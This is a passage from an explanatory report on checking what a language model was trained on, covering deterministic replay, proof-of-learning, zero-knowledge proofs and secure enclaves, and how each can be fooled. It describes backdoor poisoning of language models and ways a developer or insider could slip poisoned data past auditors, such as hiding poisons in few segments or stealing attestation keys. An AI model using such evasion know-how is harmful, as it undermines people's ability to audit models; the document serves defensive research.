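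Researchers can find the exact worst case instead of a loose limit, but so far only for tiny problems. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the poisoning, the training and the final test as one optimisation problem. The models had a single linear layer and were trained on 80 to 320 examples. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. The result also holds for only one random seed and one data order.

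*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) lets a developer make more detailed assumptions about the attacker, with separate limits on how many training examples the attacker alters, how much each one changes, and how much the attacker alters the input at test time. The method trains classifiers on random, noisy samples of the data and averages their predictions. The guarantee assumes that the attacker replaces examples rather than inserting or deleting them, so it doesn't cover someone who publishes new web pages unless the developer can treat those pages as replacements for others.

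### What a user has to take on trust

Suppose a developer says it trained 1,001 models on separate data and that the answer they voted for can withstand 299 poisoned training examples. A customer who sees only the answer has to trust the reported vote. With all the weights, the customer could recount the vote but could not tell whether the models were really trained on separate data. Differential privacy is no easier to check from the weights, because it is a property of all the results that training could have produced, and the customer has only one of them.

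An honest developer can also break the guarantee by accident. Levine and Feizi found that their borrowed image-training code adjusted every image using averages from the whole dataset. One poisoned image could have shifted those averages and affected every model, so they had to recalculate the averages separately for each part of the dataset. A tokenizer built from the whole corpus could create the same problem for language models. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, for instance, does not cover its tokenizer.

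The mathematics behind a guarantee can also be wrong. *Provable Robustness* reports that an earlier published analysis of DP-SGD did not account for the combined effect of several poisoned examples in the same batch. The certificates from that analysis therefore needed correcting, even for a developer who had followed the method exactly.

Finally, the user has to accept the developer's description of the attacker. All of these guarantees assume that the attacker changes only a limited amount of data and does not alter the training program. They do not cover an insider who can edit the code, replace the finished weights or choose the supposedly random noise. A dishonest developer could also skip the method entirely, and proving that the method was run, without publishing the data, requires cryptography or secure hardware.

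## Can a training run be checked by repeating parts of it?

A verifier who has the training record can repeat parts of a training run and check that they lead to the weights the developer reported. In 2026 a company trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model whose training steps anyone can repeat exactly. A matching replay confirms that the developer used the data it declared, but that data may still be poisoned.

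### Why two runs on the same data differ

A developer who runs the same code twice on the same corpus usually gets two different models. Part of the difference comes from deliberate randomness, because the training program gives the network random starting weights and shuffles the data. A number called the seed determines both, but recording it isn't always enough to repeat them. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that different makes of processor turn the same seed into different random numbers, and that ordinary data-loading programs change the order of the examples when the number of processors changes.

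Rounding causes the rest. Computers store weights with a fixed number of digits, so they round the result of almost every calculation. A 32-bit number has 24 binary digits of precision, which means that near 100 million it can represent only every eighth whole number. The order of addition can then change the answer:

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0

In the second line, −10⁸ + 1 should be −99,999,999. The nearest number the computer can store is −10⁸, so the 1 disappears.

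Training involves adding up very long lists of numbers. A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training, splits each list among many parallel workers. In the fastest methods, each worker adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on tiny delays that vary from run to run. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this variation to the additions in the model's attention calculations.

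Software can force a fixed order on one machine, but another model of GPU may divide the list differently. Donaghy and colleagues therefore distinguish determinism (the same result every time on the same machine) from reproducibility (the same result on different hardware). A verifier that uses its own computers may need reproducibility. *Hawkeye* (2026) considers an auditor who repeats GPU work on an ordinary processor, and points out that even a correct computation may not match bit for bit.

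### How a rounding error grows

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so an error in one step carries over into the next. Let *δ*ₜ be the difference between two runs' weights after *t* steps. In the simplest form of training,

*δ*ₜ₊₁ ≈ *δ*ₜ − η*H*ₜ*δ*ₜ + *r*ₜ,

where η is the learning rate, *H*ₜ is the Hessian (the curvature of the training loss), and *r*ₜ is the new rounding error. The difference grows in any direction where the loss curves downwards. If it grew by only 0.1% per step, 10,000 steps would multiply it by about 22,000.

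In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) repeated training runs on three types of NVIDIA GPU to see whether the results matched. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare, using the same software and seed with deterministic settings switched on. Runs on the same type of GPU gave identical results, but the weights from different types diverged further as training went on, and models with similar overall accuracy gave quite different predictions. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) likewise reports that a model can, after retraining, get individual examples wrong that it used to get right.

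A verifier who repeated a whole run on different hardware and compared the final weights would find a mismatch even if the developer were honest. The difference between the two runs has little time to grow over a short stretch of training, so most methods of checking a run start from a saved checkpoint and repeat only the steps up to the next one.

### The price of exact repetition

Fixing the order of every addition makes exact repetition possible but slows training. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepOps, a library that fixes the order on different NVIDIA GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues, from the same company, Gensyn, extended RepOps to clusters of GPUs and used it to train Open-1B on 400 billion tokens. In September 2026 they published the model with its corpus, code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

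| What repeats exactly | Cost |
|---|---|
| The backward pass of attention, which works out how to adjust the weights (Qiang and colleagues) | Up to 37.9% lower throughput, some of which better scheduling recovers |
| Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on one GPU (Arun and colleagues) | 67% more time on a large GPU, 374% more on a small one |
| Training Open-1B on 48 GPUs, with steps that NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors can all repeat (Donaghy and colleagues) | About 5 times as long as standard training, or nearly 7 times when the program also fingerprints the result of every step |

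The last row understates the drawbacks of exact training. Open-1B saves time by doing most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which loses some accuracy. With the usual 16-bit numbers, exact training on a single eight-GPU machine was 12 times slower than standard training. Partly because of the expense, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 model. Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2.

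Repeating a run exactly adds much less overhead when the hardware is of the same kind. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it made the software for training and running its latest models deterministic from end to end, mainly for debugging and stability, with "minimal performance overhead". Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, write that deterministic training is becoming standard practice in industry. A large developer may therefore already be able to repeat its own runs exactly. An outside verifier benefits only if the developer shares the corpus and the checkpoints, and the verifier can use the same kind of hardware.

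Repeating all of Open-1B's training on one GPU of the kind Gensyn used would take more than three and a half years, but a single step would take about 20 minutes. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose sharing the work among many volunteers, each of whom would repeat a few steps and compare the results with the published fingerprints. Gensyn has already tested this kind of comparison on a small scale. Engineering problems forced it to restart the run several times from an earlier checkpoint, and it validated each restart by comparing the fingerprints of the repeated steps with the originals.

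### Data that the model writes during training

In reinforcement learning, much of the data doesn't exist before the run, because the model generates the answers it trains on. To repeat a step, a verifier needs either a log of those answers and their scores or a way to reproduce them exactly.

Regenerating a model's answers exactly is difficult because a rounding difference can change one token, and with it the rest of the answer. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The software initially reduced throughput by 61.5%. Another team cut that loss to about 34% and helped extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

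Without such software, the answers exist only in the developer's logs, and if the developer deletes the logs, the verifier has nothing to repeat. Even with a complete log, recomputing the weight updates from the logged answers and scores doesn't show that the scorer actually gave those scores. If the scorer is a model, the verifier can run it again. Human ratings can't be recomputed, so if an insider changed them before they were logged, the recomputed updates would still match the log.

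### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed the basic method for checking a run in pieces in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check the work of hired computers. The prover (the developer making the claim) saves checkpoints during training and records which examples went into each batch. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, restarts training from the first checkpoint in each pair, and compares the result with the second.

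Because of rounding, the verifier has to allow some difference. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measure it as

error = ‖*Ŵ* − *W*′‖ / ‖*Ŵ* − *W*‖,

where *W* is the starting checkpoint, *W*′ is the prover's next checkpoint and *Ŵ* is the verifier's own result. The error is 0 for a perfect match. It is 1 if the prover did no training at all and saved the same weights twice. The verifier accepts any error below a chosen tolerance.

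Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a record would take at least as much computing as honest training. Nguyen and colleagues recount that other researchers later found ways to produce false records with less computing. Srivastava and colleagues trace the weakness partly to hardware noise, because a verifier who has to tolerate rounding errors from honest training will also accept dishonest changes of the same size.

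A loose tolerance can let incomplete training pass, as one of Nguyen and colleagues' own tests shows. They trained small networks of up to 500,000 parameters and set each tolerance by repeating segments of an honest run. For a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, the GPU's results were so inconsistent that the tolerance varied between 0.05 and 0.84. In one fake run, the prover stopped training 35 steps into a 50-step segment. The segment still passed because its error was 0.58, below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

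A tighter tolerance would have caught it but might also have rejected honest runs. Even with these loose settings, the replay wrongly rejected about 3% of honest runs of that network. Suliman and colleagues found that existing forged logs leave errors far larger than those from rounding in honest runs. This finding therefore helps most when the verifier's hardware is consistent enough to allow a tight tolerance.

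Proof-of-learning also assumes that a cheater wants credit for training without doing the computation. An attacker who plants a backdoor may be willing to carry out the full training run and only want to conceal some of the data.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses that attacker. The prover gives the verifier the corpus, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier must decide whether this corpus, and no other, produced the model.

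The first part of their method fixes the seed in advance. The prover computes it from the corpus itself:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*).

Here *H* is a cryptographic hash, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the training examples, ∘ means joining the hashes end to end, and *r* is a short random number that lets the prover run more than one experiment. The seed determines the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character in one document produces a completely different seed and therefore a different order. This blocks a known way of forging a record, in which the forger works backwards from a finished model and invents data, or a data order, that would lead to it.

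The second part uses the fact that a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just trained on. The verifier measures how well a checkpoint *W* has memorised a document *d*:

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on *d*.

A high value means the model predicts *d* better than documents it has never seen. Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of each stretch of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then faded. Published checkpoints from Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern, more clearly in the larger models, although the effect seemed to weaken near the end of training as the learning rate fell.

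If a prover claims that a model was trained on certain documents between two checkpoints, the model's memorisation of those documents should jump at the second checkpoint. Testing 1% of the documents in this way takes about 1.3% of the computing used for the original training. The test exposed a record that switched from one training run to another partway through, because the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier data. It also exposed checkpoints that the researchers had made by averaging real ones instead of training.

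The same test can give an upper bound on how much of the declared data a prover skipped. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so if 10% of held-out documents and 6% of declared documents fall below a given memorisation jump, the prover skipped at most about 60% of the declared documents. In the GPT-2 experiments, this estimate distinguished honest training from runs that had skipped as little as 5% of the data in a segment. The verifier can then repeat any suspicious segment to check it.

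Undeclared data is harder to detect because the verifier has no copy of it to test for memorisation. Choi and colleagues added data to a single segment of the GPT-2 run, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more in the form of computer code. The memorisation test did not detect either addition. But the weights moved unusually far during the altered segment, and repeating the segment showed a clear difference.

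A backdoor can require much less than 5% of a segment's data. Each segment of the GPT-2 run contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% is roughly 25 million. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack totaled about 420,000 tokens, one-sixtieth as many. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss modest additions in a few segments and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. It can also miss a small direct change to the weights.

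It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because a prover cannot compute a seed from data that doesn't exist yet. The verifier sees all of the developer's data, code and weights, and Choi and colleagues leave confidentiality to later work.

### Checking each step as it happens

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, October 2025) introduced Proof-of-Training-Steps, which checks a training run while it is under way. After each step, the trainer reports the new weights and the batch of examples that supposedly produced them. An auditor immediately repeats the step and compares the results. This suits an employer who wants to catch an insider before a backdoor takes hold.

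To save time, the auditor updates only the network's last layer, which turns the model's internal activity into predictions of the next token. This works because, within a single step, the correct update to that layer doesn't depend on updates to the others. Updating only the last layer made the check up to three times faster than the training step.

The team tested four published models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The dishonest trainer claimed to have used a clean batch but had poisoned some of it so that a trigger would make the model refuse ordinary requests or comply with harmful ones. In three of the four models, the last layer's weights differed noticeably from the auditor's when 10% of the batch was poisoned. In the fourth, a Llama model, the difference appeared only at 50%, but checking a few more layers improved detection.

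The check caught poisoning early enough to limit some of the damage. The refusal backdoor worked on 69% to 88% of triggered requests when a quarter of the batch was poisoned, but on 16% to 56% when 10% was poisoned, a level the auditor would usually notice. If the trainer secretly ran up to three extra poisoned steps before reporting, the difference became more obvious to the auditor.

However, 10% of a batch is far more than some attacks need, and the team doesn't report results for smaller shares. The trainer and the auditor also need identical hardware. The method becomes less reliable if the auditor checks several steps at once, because the layers that the auditor doesn't update increasingly differ from the trainer's. Seddik and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning, and it doesn't suit LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that doesn't change the last layer.

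### Settling a dispute between two runs

Without hardware noise, the verifier would need no tolerance, and even one extra document would produce a mismatch. Srivastava and colleagues eliminated this noise on three types of GPU without forcing them to add numbers in the same order. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits. Two GPUs then usually get the same result, because the rounding removes the digits in which they differ.

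The two GPUs can still produce different results when a value falls almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one may round up and the other down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in these cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. With these logs, the auditor obtained exactly the same weights as the trainer for both ResNet-50 and GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The GPT-2 logs took up about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed only around 20 of the recorded decisions.

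A dishonest trainer could falsify the rounding log, but each false entry can only move a number to a neighbouring value, and only in the few places where the auditor would follow the log. The trainer must still use the agreed data and settings. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this leaves the trainer too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, but they call for more research on what a trainer could do with that freedom.

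Exact results also make it easy to locate a deviation. Computer scientists call this approach "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it. An auditor who has doubts repeats the whole run. Both sides fingerprint their checkpoints, then repeatedly combine the fingerprints in pairs until each side has one for the whole run. If the two differ, the sides compare fingerprints for each half of the run to find the first disagreement, then keep halving the part that contains it. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons identify the first disputed stretch, and a judge needs to repeat only that stretch.

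*Verde* narrows the dispute further, to a single operation. A client gives the same training job to two or more companies and compares their results. If the results differ, a referee finds the first training step where they diverged, then the first operation within that step that differs, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The companies have to repeat some training to provide the details needed for the search, but this is less than 6% of the run if each saves 20 checkpoints at every level of the search.

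The client gets the right result as long as at least one of the companies is honest. If all of them cheat in the same way, there is no dispute, so nobody notices. The client has to pay for the training at least twice, on top of the extra cost of exact arithmetic. Choi and colleagues point out that a government repeating every training run would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

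*TAO* (2025) avoids the slower arithmetic by accepting small differences, with a separate limit for each kind of operation. These limits can be much tighter than one tolerance for a whole segment because errors can't build up. But they again allow some changes that are too small to detect.

### How many segments to repeat

A verifier who lacks the resources to repeat the whole run can repeat a random sample of its segments. Suppose the record has 1,000 segments, 10 of them deviate from what happened, and the verifier repeats 50. Each deviating segment has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all ten are left out is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the verifier catches the prover about 40% of the time.

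If ten of the 1,000 segments deviated, the verifier would have to repeat about 260 segments for a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten. If only one deviated, the verifier would have to repeat 950 for the same chance, which would save little work compared with repeating the whole run.

More generally, if a share *s* of the segments is false and the verifier repeats *k*, the chance of catching at least one is at least

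1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this formula by inventing part of a run and repeating ten segments. When they invented 10% of the run, the formula gave the fake at most a 35% chance of passing, but it passed 31% to 49% of the time, depending on the type of network. Chance in the random draws explained most of the excess. When they invented half of the run, no fake passed. But if a prover had tampered with only one segment, for example to plant a backdoor, the verifier would have repeated that segment in 1.5% to 12% of cases.

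An insider who adds undeclared poisons can therefore lower the risk of being caught by putting them in fewer segments. If 250 undeclared documents were spread over 250 of the 1,000 segments, repeating 50 segments would almost certainly catch one, provided the replay was exact enough to reveal a single extra document. If the insider put them all in ten segments, the chance would be back to 40%. Concentrating the poisons may make them less effective, however, since Souly and colleagues found that each one had less effect when many shared a batch.

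A sample protects the verifier only if the prover cannot predict it. Before the verifier draws the segments, the prover must commit to the whole run by publishing a short fingerprint that fixes the checkpoints without revealing them. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the verifier draws segments one pass through the data at a time, so a prover who has seen the last draw could invent the rest of the run without risk. They therefore recommend deciding independently for each segment whether to repeat it.

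A verifier must also check that each segment starts from the weights the previous one ended with, and that the last segment ends with the model the developer delivered. Otherwise the prover could submit a genuine record of one run and the model from another. The published design doesn't require these checks, although comparing fingerprints would be enough to do them.

### What a perfect replay cannot show

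A replay checks whether a training run matches the developer's description of it, so a poisoned run passes if the description includes the poison. Souly and colleagues could have declared every document used to train their 13-billion-parameter model, which was backdoored to produce gibberish. A verifier who repeated the whole run would have obtained the same weights, including the backdoor. Seddik and colleagues' auditor caught the trainer because the trainer had lied about the batch. If the trainer had handed over the poisoned examples and called them ordinary data, the weights would have matched.

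| What happened | Does an exact replay reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An outsider's poisoned web pages entered the declared corpus | No |
| An insider altered documents before the developer committed to the corpus | No, unless somebody kept the originals |
| An insider or the developer trained on undeclared examples | Yes, if the verifier repeats the affected steps |
| The developer declared poisoned data that looks harmless | No |
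| Somebody replaced the finished model | Yes, if the verifier compares the final checkpoint with the model in use |

A replay would still match if the developer had tampered with the random numbers used in training, as long as it declared the numbers it used. Choi and colleagues suggest computing the random seed from the corpus, which leaves the developer much less room to tamper.

Replay is thus most useful against a dishonest developer or an insider who works late in the process, and useless against someone who can only publish web pages. Donaghy and colleagues say that auditing Open-1B can detect backdoors that come from undisclosed data. They don't claim that it removes biases in the disclosed data, most of which comes from public web collections.

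Even so, a verified corpus makes other investigations more reliable. An auditor who searches a corpus for poison, or tries to trace a behaviour to particular documents, normally has to trust that the developer handed over the right files. After a successful replay of the whole run, the auditor knows that any poison in the training data is in those files, even if it is hard to recognise.

Exact repetition also helps when testing suspect documents directly by retraining the model without them. Since the hardware adds no noise, any difference between the two models must start with the missing documents. But removing harmless documents would also change the weights slightly, and that change would grow over thousands of steps, as a rounding error does. The seed alone greatly affected how well Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the run several times with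 the suspect documents and several times without them before attributing the behaviour to those documents.

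## Can cryptography or secure hardware show what a model was trained on?

Cryptographic proofs can tie a model to its training data, but so far only for small models or for fine-tuning. Secure hardware can do the same for much larger models with modest overhead, if nobody with physical access tampers with the machine. Both methods keep the data secret, but neither shows that the data has not been poisoned.

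Developers don't want to publish their training data, and verifiers have good reason not to take a developer's word for what a model was trained on. Repeating parts of the training run would show whether the developer's account is true, but only to a verifier with access to the data, code and checkpoints.

### Fixing the corpus without publishing it

A developer can begin by publishing a commitment to its corpus, usually in the form of a hash tree. It hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. For four documents with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄,

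root = *H*(*H*(*h*₁ ∘ *h*₂) ∘ *H*(*h*₃ ∘ *h*₄)),

where *H* and ∘ again stand for hashing and joining end to end. The root is typically 32 bytes long, however large the corpus, and changing one character in one document changes it.

To prove that the third document is in the corpus, the developer reveals it along with *h*₄ and *H*(*h*₁ ∘ *h*₂). The verifier hashes the document, combines the result with the other two hashes, and checks that the outcome matches the published root. The other three documents stay secret as long as the developer mixed a random number into each document's hash. Otherwise, anyone who guessed the fourth document could hash it and confirm the guess. Doubling the corpus adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for the earlier example of 260 million documents would contain 28 hashes and take up less than a kilobyte.

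The same tree allows spot checks. After the developer publishes the root, the verifier picks positions at random, and the developer must reveal the documents at those positions and prove that they match the root. The sample of 3.1 million documents calculated earlier is 1.2% of the corpus, so the developer could keep the rest private.

A commitment also helps if researchers later discover web pages that someone wrote to plant a backdoor. The developer can prove that a page is in the corpus, which is much stronger evidence than membership inference provides. If each document's hash determines its position in the tree, the developer can also prove that a page is absent by showing that its position is empty. This doesn't rule out near-copies, because a copy of the page with one extra space has a different hash and therefore a different position.

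On its own, the root says nothing about training. A developer could commit to an encyclopaedia and train on something else.

### Proving the run in zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a proof of training, the statement is that a given training program, run on the committed data, produces the committed weights.

Such a proof is useful only if checking it takes much less work than repeating the run. An old trick for checking matrix multiplication shows how that is possible. Suppose the prover says that two matrices *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, multiply to give *C*. Redoing the multiplication by the standard method takes about *n*³ steps. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers *r* and check that

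*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*,

which takes about 3*n*². If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For *n* = 4,096, the check takes about 1,400 times less work. Proofs of training extend this idea. The prover turns each training step into a long list of equations, commits to the numbers in them, and shows that the equations hold at points chosen at random afterwards.

Some parts of a network are harder to handle in a zero-knowledge proof than matrix multiplication. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) had to design a special proof for ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They knew of no earlier zero-knowledge proof of training that could handle networks with a million parameters. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), their system takes tens of seconds to prove a forward and backward pass through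 a 10-million-parameter network.

A full run has many such steps, and a separate proof for each would be unwieldy. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a system called Kaizen, in which each new proof also proves that the previous one is valid. The verifier therefore needs only the latest proof, which is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the run or large the dataset. But the proofs are slow to produce. For VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, Kaizen needs 15 minutes for each training step, which covers only 16 images.

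That speed is far too slow for language models. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. If proving time grew only in proportion to those 17 billion, one step on 16 examples would take about 18 days, and 10,000 steps would take almost 500 years. Real training steps also use far more than 16 examples. More machines or a faster system would help, but even at zkDL's speed each small step would take many hours.

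| What the proof covers | Size of the model | Time to produce the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a logistic regression, a model with one layer (an early system, as rerun by Liang and colleagues) | 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes, plus about an hour for the commitment | 350 MB |
| One training step of VGG-11 (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | 10 million | 15 minutes | 1.63 MB |
| One test of a finished language model on 512 tokens (Liang and colleagues) | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds, plus 2–3 minutes for the commitment | 18–21 MB |

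The proof in the last row shows how well a finished model predicts text, not how it was trained. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, took this approach because they consider proving the training run impractical for language models. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The proof takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking it takes less than half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, made on artificial data, not timings of one complete proof.

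An auditor could use this to check a secret list of suspected triggers, or to measure a model's loss on a document for membership inference, without receiving the weights. For one of the smaller models, 3,000 prompts would take about 42 hours at roughly 50 seconds each. The results would have the same limits as any other test of a finished model, because the proof guarantees the score but provides no information about how the developer trained the model.

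Proofs of training are more realistic for fine-tuning. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes proofs that cover every part of LoRA fine-tuning, including the weight updates, for models with billions of parameters. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, so there is much less to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds rules about the data. Its proofs fail if the developer uses an excluded example, skips or reorders updates, or exceeds a quota, and the verifier learns only that the developer followed the rules. If the quotas capped each supplier's share of the data, they could weaken an attack like Phantom Transfer, whose success depended on how much of the data was poisoned.

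Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, note that a prover who picks the random seed can bias the model and still produce a valid proof of training, because the prover followed the algorithm exactly. The random-features backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues exploits similar control over randomness. Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by proving that the finished model is close to the mathematical optimum for the data. Their method works only for convex problems, which have no misleading local optima, so it doesn't apply to neural network training. For neural networks, the prover can instead derive the seed from the corpus, as Choi and colleagues suggested for replay.

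Proofs of this kind could also confirm that a developer used differential privacy. Liang and colleagues cite a system that does this, but it took 100 hours for a model with 41,000 parameters.

### Letting the processor sign for the run

Secure hardware replaces the mathematical proof with a signature from the processor. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, runs a program in isolation from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the operating system should not be able to read or change it. Intel and AMD sell server processors with this feature, and Nvidia has added it to its recent GPUs.

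An attestation from an enclave takes four steps:

1. The processor hashes the program as it loads.
2. The program does its work and hashes its inputs and outputs.
3. The processor signs all of these hashes with a key that is supposed never to leave the hardware.
4. The verifier checks the signature, uses the chipmaker's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and compares the program's hash with that of code it has inspected.

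Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, applied this to training. Their enclave trains a model and signs a statement containing the hashes of the dataset, the network's design and the finished weights. They trained six small models, the largest with 14.7 million parameters, on an Intel processor. Training a VGG-11 with 9.2 million parameters, close in size to Kaizen's model, for ten passes over 11,852 photographs of faces took 311 minutes, and the hashing and signing added 1.2 seconds. Kaizen could prove about 20 training steps in that time.

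Across the six models, hashing and signing added at most 0.32% overhead. Duddu and colleagues measured this against training that already ran inside the enclave, so the figure excludes the overhead of the enclave itself and of using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU.

Larger models need GPUs and more data than fits in an enclave's memory. The data then has to stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could swap documents after the enclave has checked them. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, deal with this by hashing each record at the moment the training program reads it. Because training reads records in random order, they multiply the hashes together:

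fingerprint = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*),

where *h* turns record *d*ᵢ and its position *i* into a large number, and the multiplication wraps around at a fixed limit. The result is the same in any order, but it changes if the owner alters a record or moves it to another position.

This protection adds substantial overhead when the task requires little computation. With the data on disk, preparing a sample of a book collection for training took 379 seconds with hashing and 236 seconds without it. With the data in protected memory, hashing added less than 1%. Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations on models of up to 8 billion parameters, using an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU, which again excludes the overhead of running in protected mode.

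*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports how much protected mode slows training on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Training steps for models of 41 to 43 billion parameters took 11% to 13% longer with 16-bit numbers, and 24% longer in one run with 8-bit numbers. The delay comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs; the calculations themselves run at normal speed. By comparison, making Open-1B exactly repeatable made its training five to seven times slower.

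Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. They tested only one machine, whereas the largest models train on thousands of GPUs in many machines. Protected mode stops GPUs in different machines from exchanging data directly, as they usually do, so the data has to take a slower route through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this would slow a large training run.

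A developer with older GPUs could protect only part of the training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the random numbers, the weights and the updates in an enclave on the main processor and sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU. The enclave checks the GPU's results by repeating a random selection of the calculations. This design suits differential privacy, whose guarantee fails if the developer can choose the noise.

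### Attested tests

Enclaves can also authenticate test results for a finished model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the developer loads the weights into an enclave, the auditor loads the test, and neither sees what the other has loaded. The enclave publishes a signed result. Users who later prompt the model receive a signed statement that the answer came from the audited model, so they could detect if the developer had swapped in a different one.

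The prototype ran three benchmarks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Most of the extra cost comes from running the model on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. The enclave accounts for a factor of about 2.2, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected GPUs to be much cheaper. They also had to compress the model to fit in limited memory, so the attested scores are for the compressed version.

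For detecting backdoors, the enclave's secrecy may be more useful than its signature, because it makes it harder for an attacker to adapt to a scanner. An auditor could load a private scanner into the enclave and run it on the weights without the developer seeing how the scanner works. The developer would still learn something from each result, so the auditor would have to limit the number of audits.

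### When the suspect owns the machine

Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chipmaker, which designs the hardware and certifies its keys. Events in 2025 showed that they also have to trust everyone with physical access to the machine.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that Intel's own checks rated as fully trustworthy. They did this by attaching a device to the servers' memory. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a set-up. With a stolen key, they could sign an attestation for any program, including one that had never run in an enclave. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU work without any protection. Two similar attacks a month earlier had worked only on machines with an older type of memory (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against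 Secure Enclaves*, 2025).

The chipmakers do not regard this as a failure of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix current processors with an update because the weakness is in the circuits that encrypt memory.

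The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a reputable cloud company and worries about hackers. It is a serious problem for attested training because the suspect may be a developer with its own data centre, who has all the physical access it needs. An insider who can edit files but can't get to the servers is much less able to defeat the attestation.

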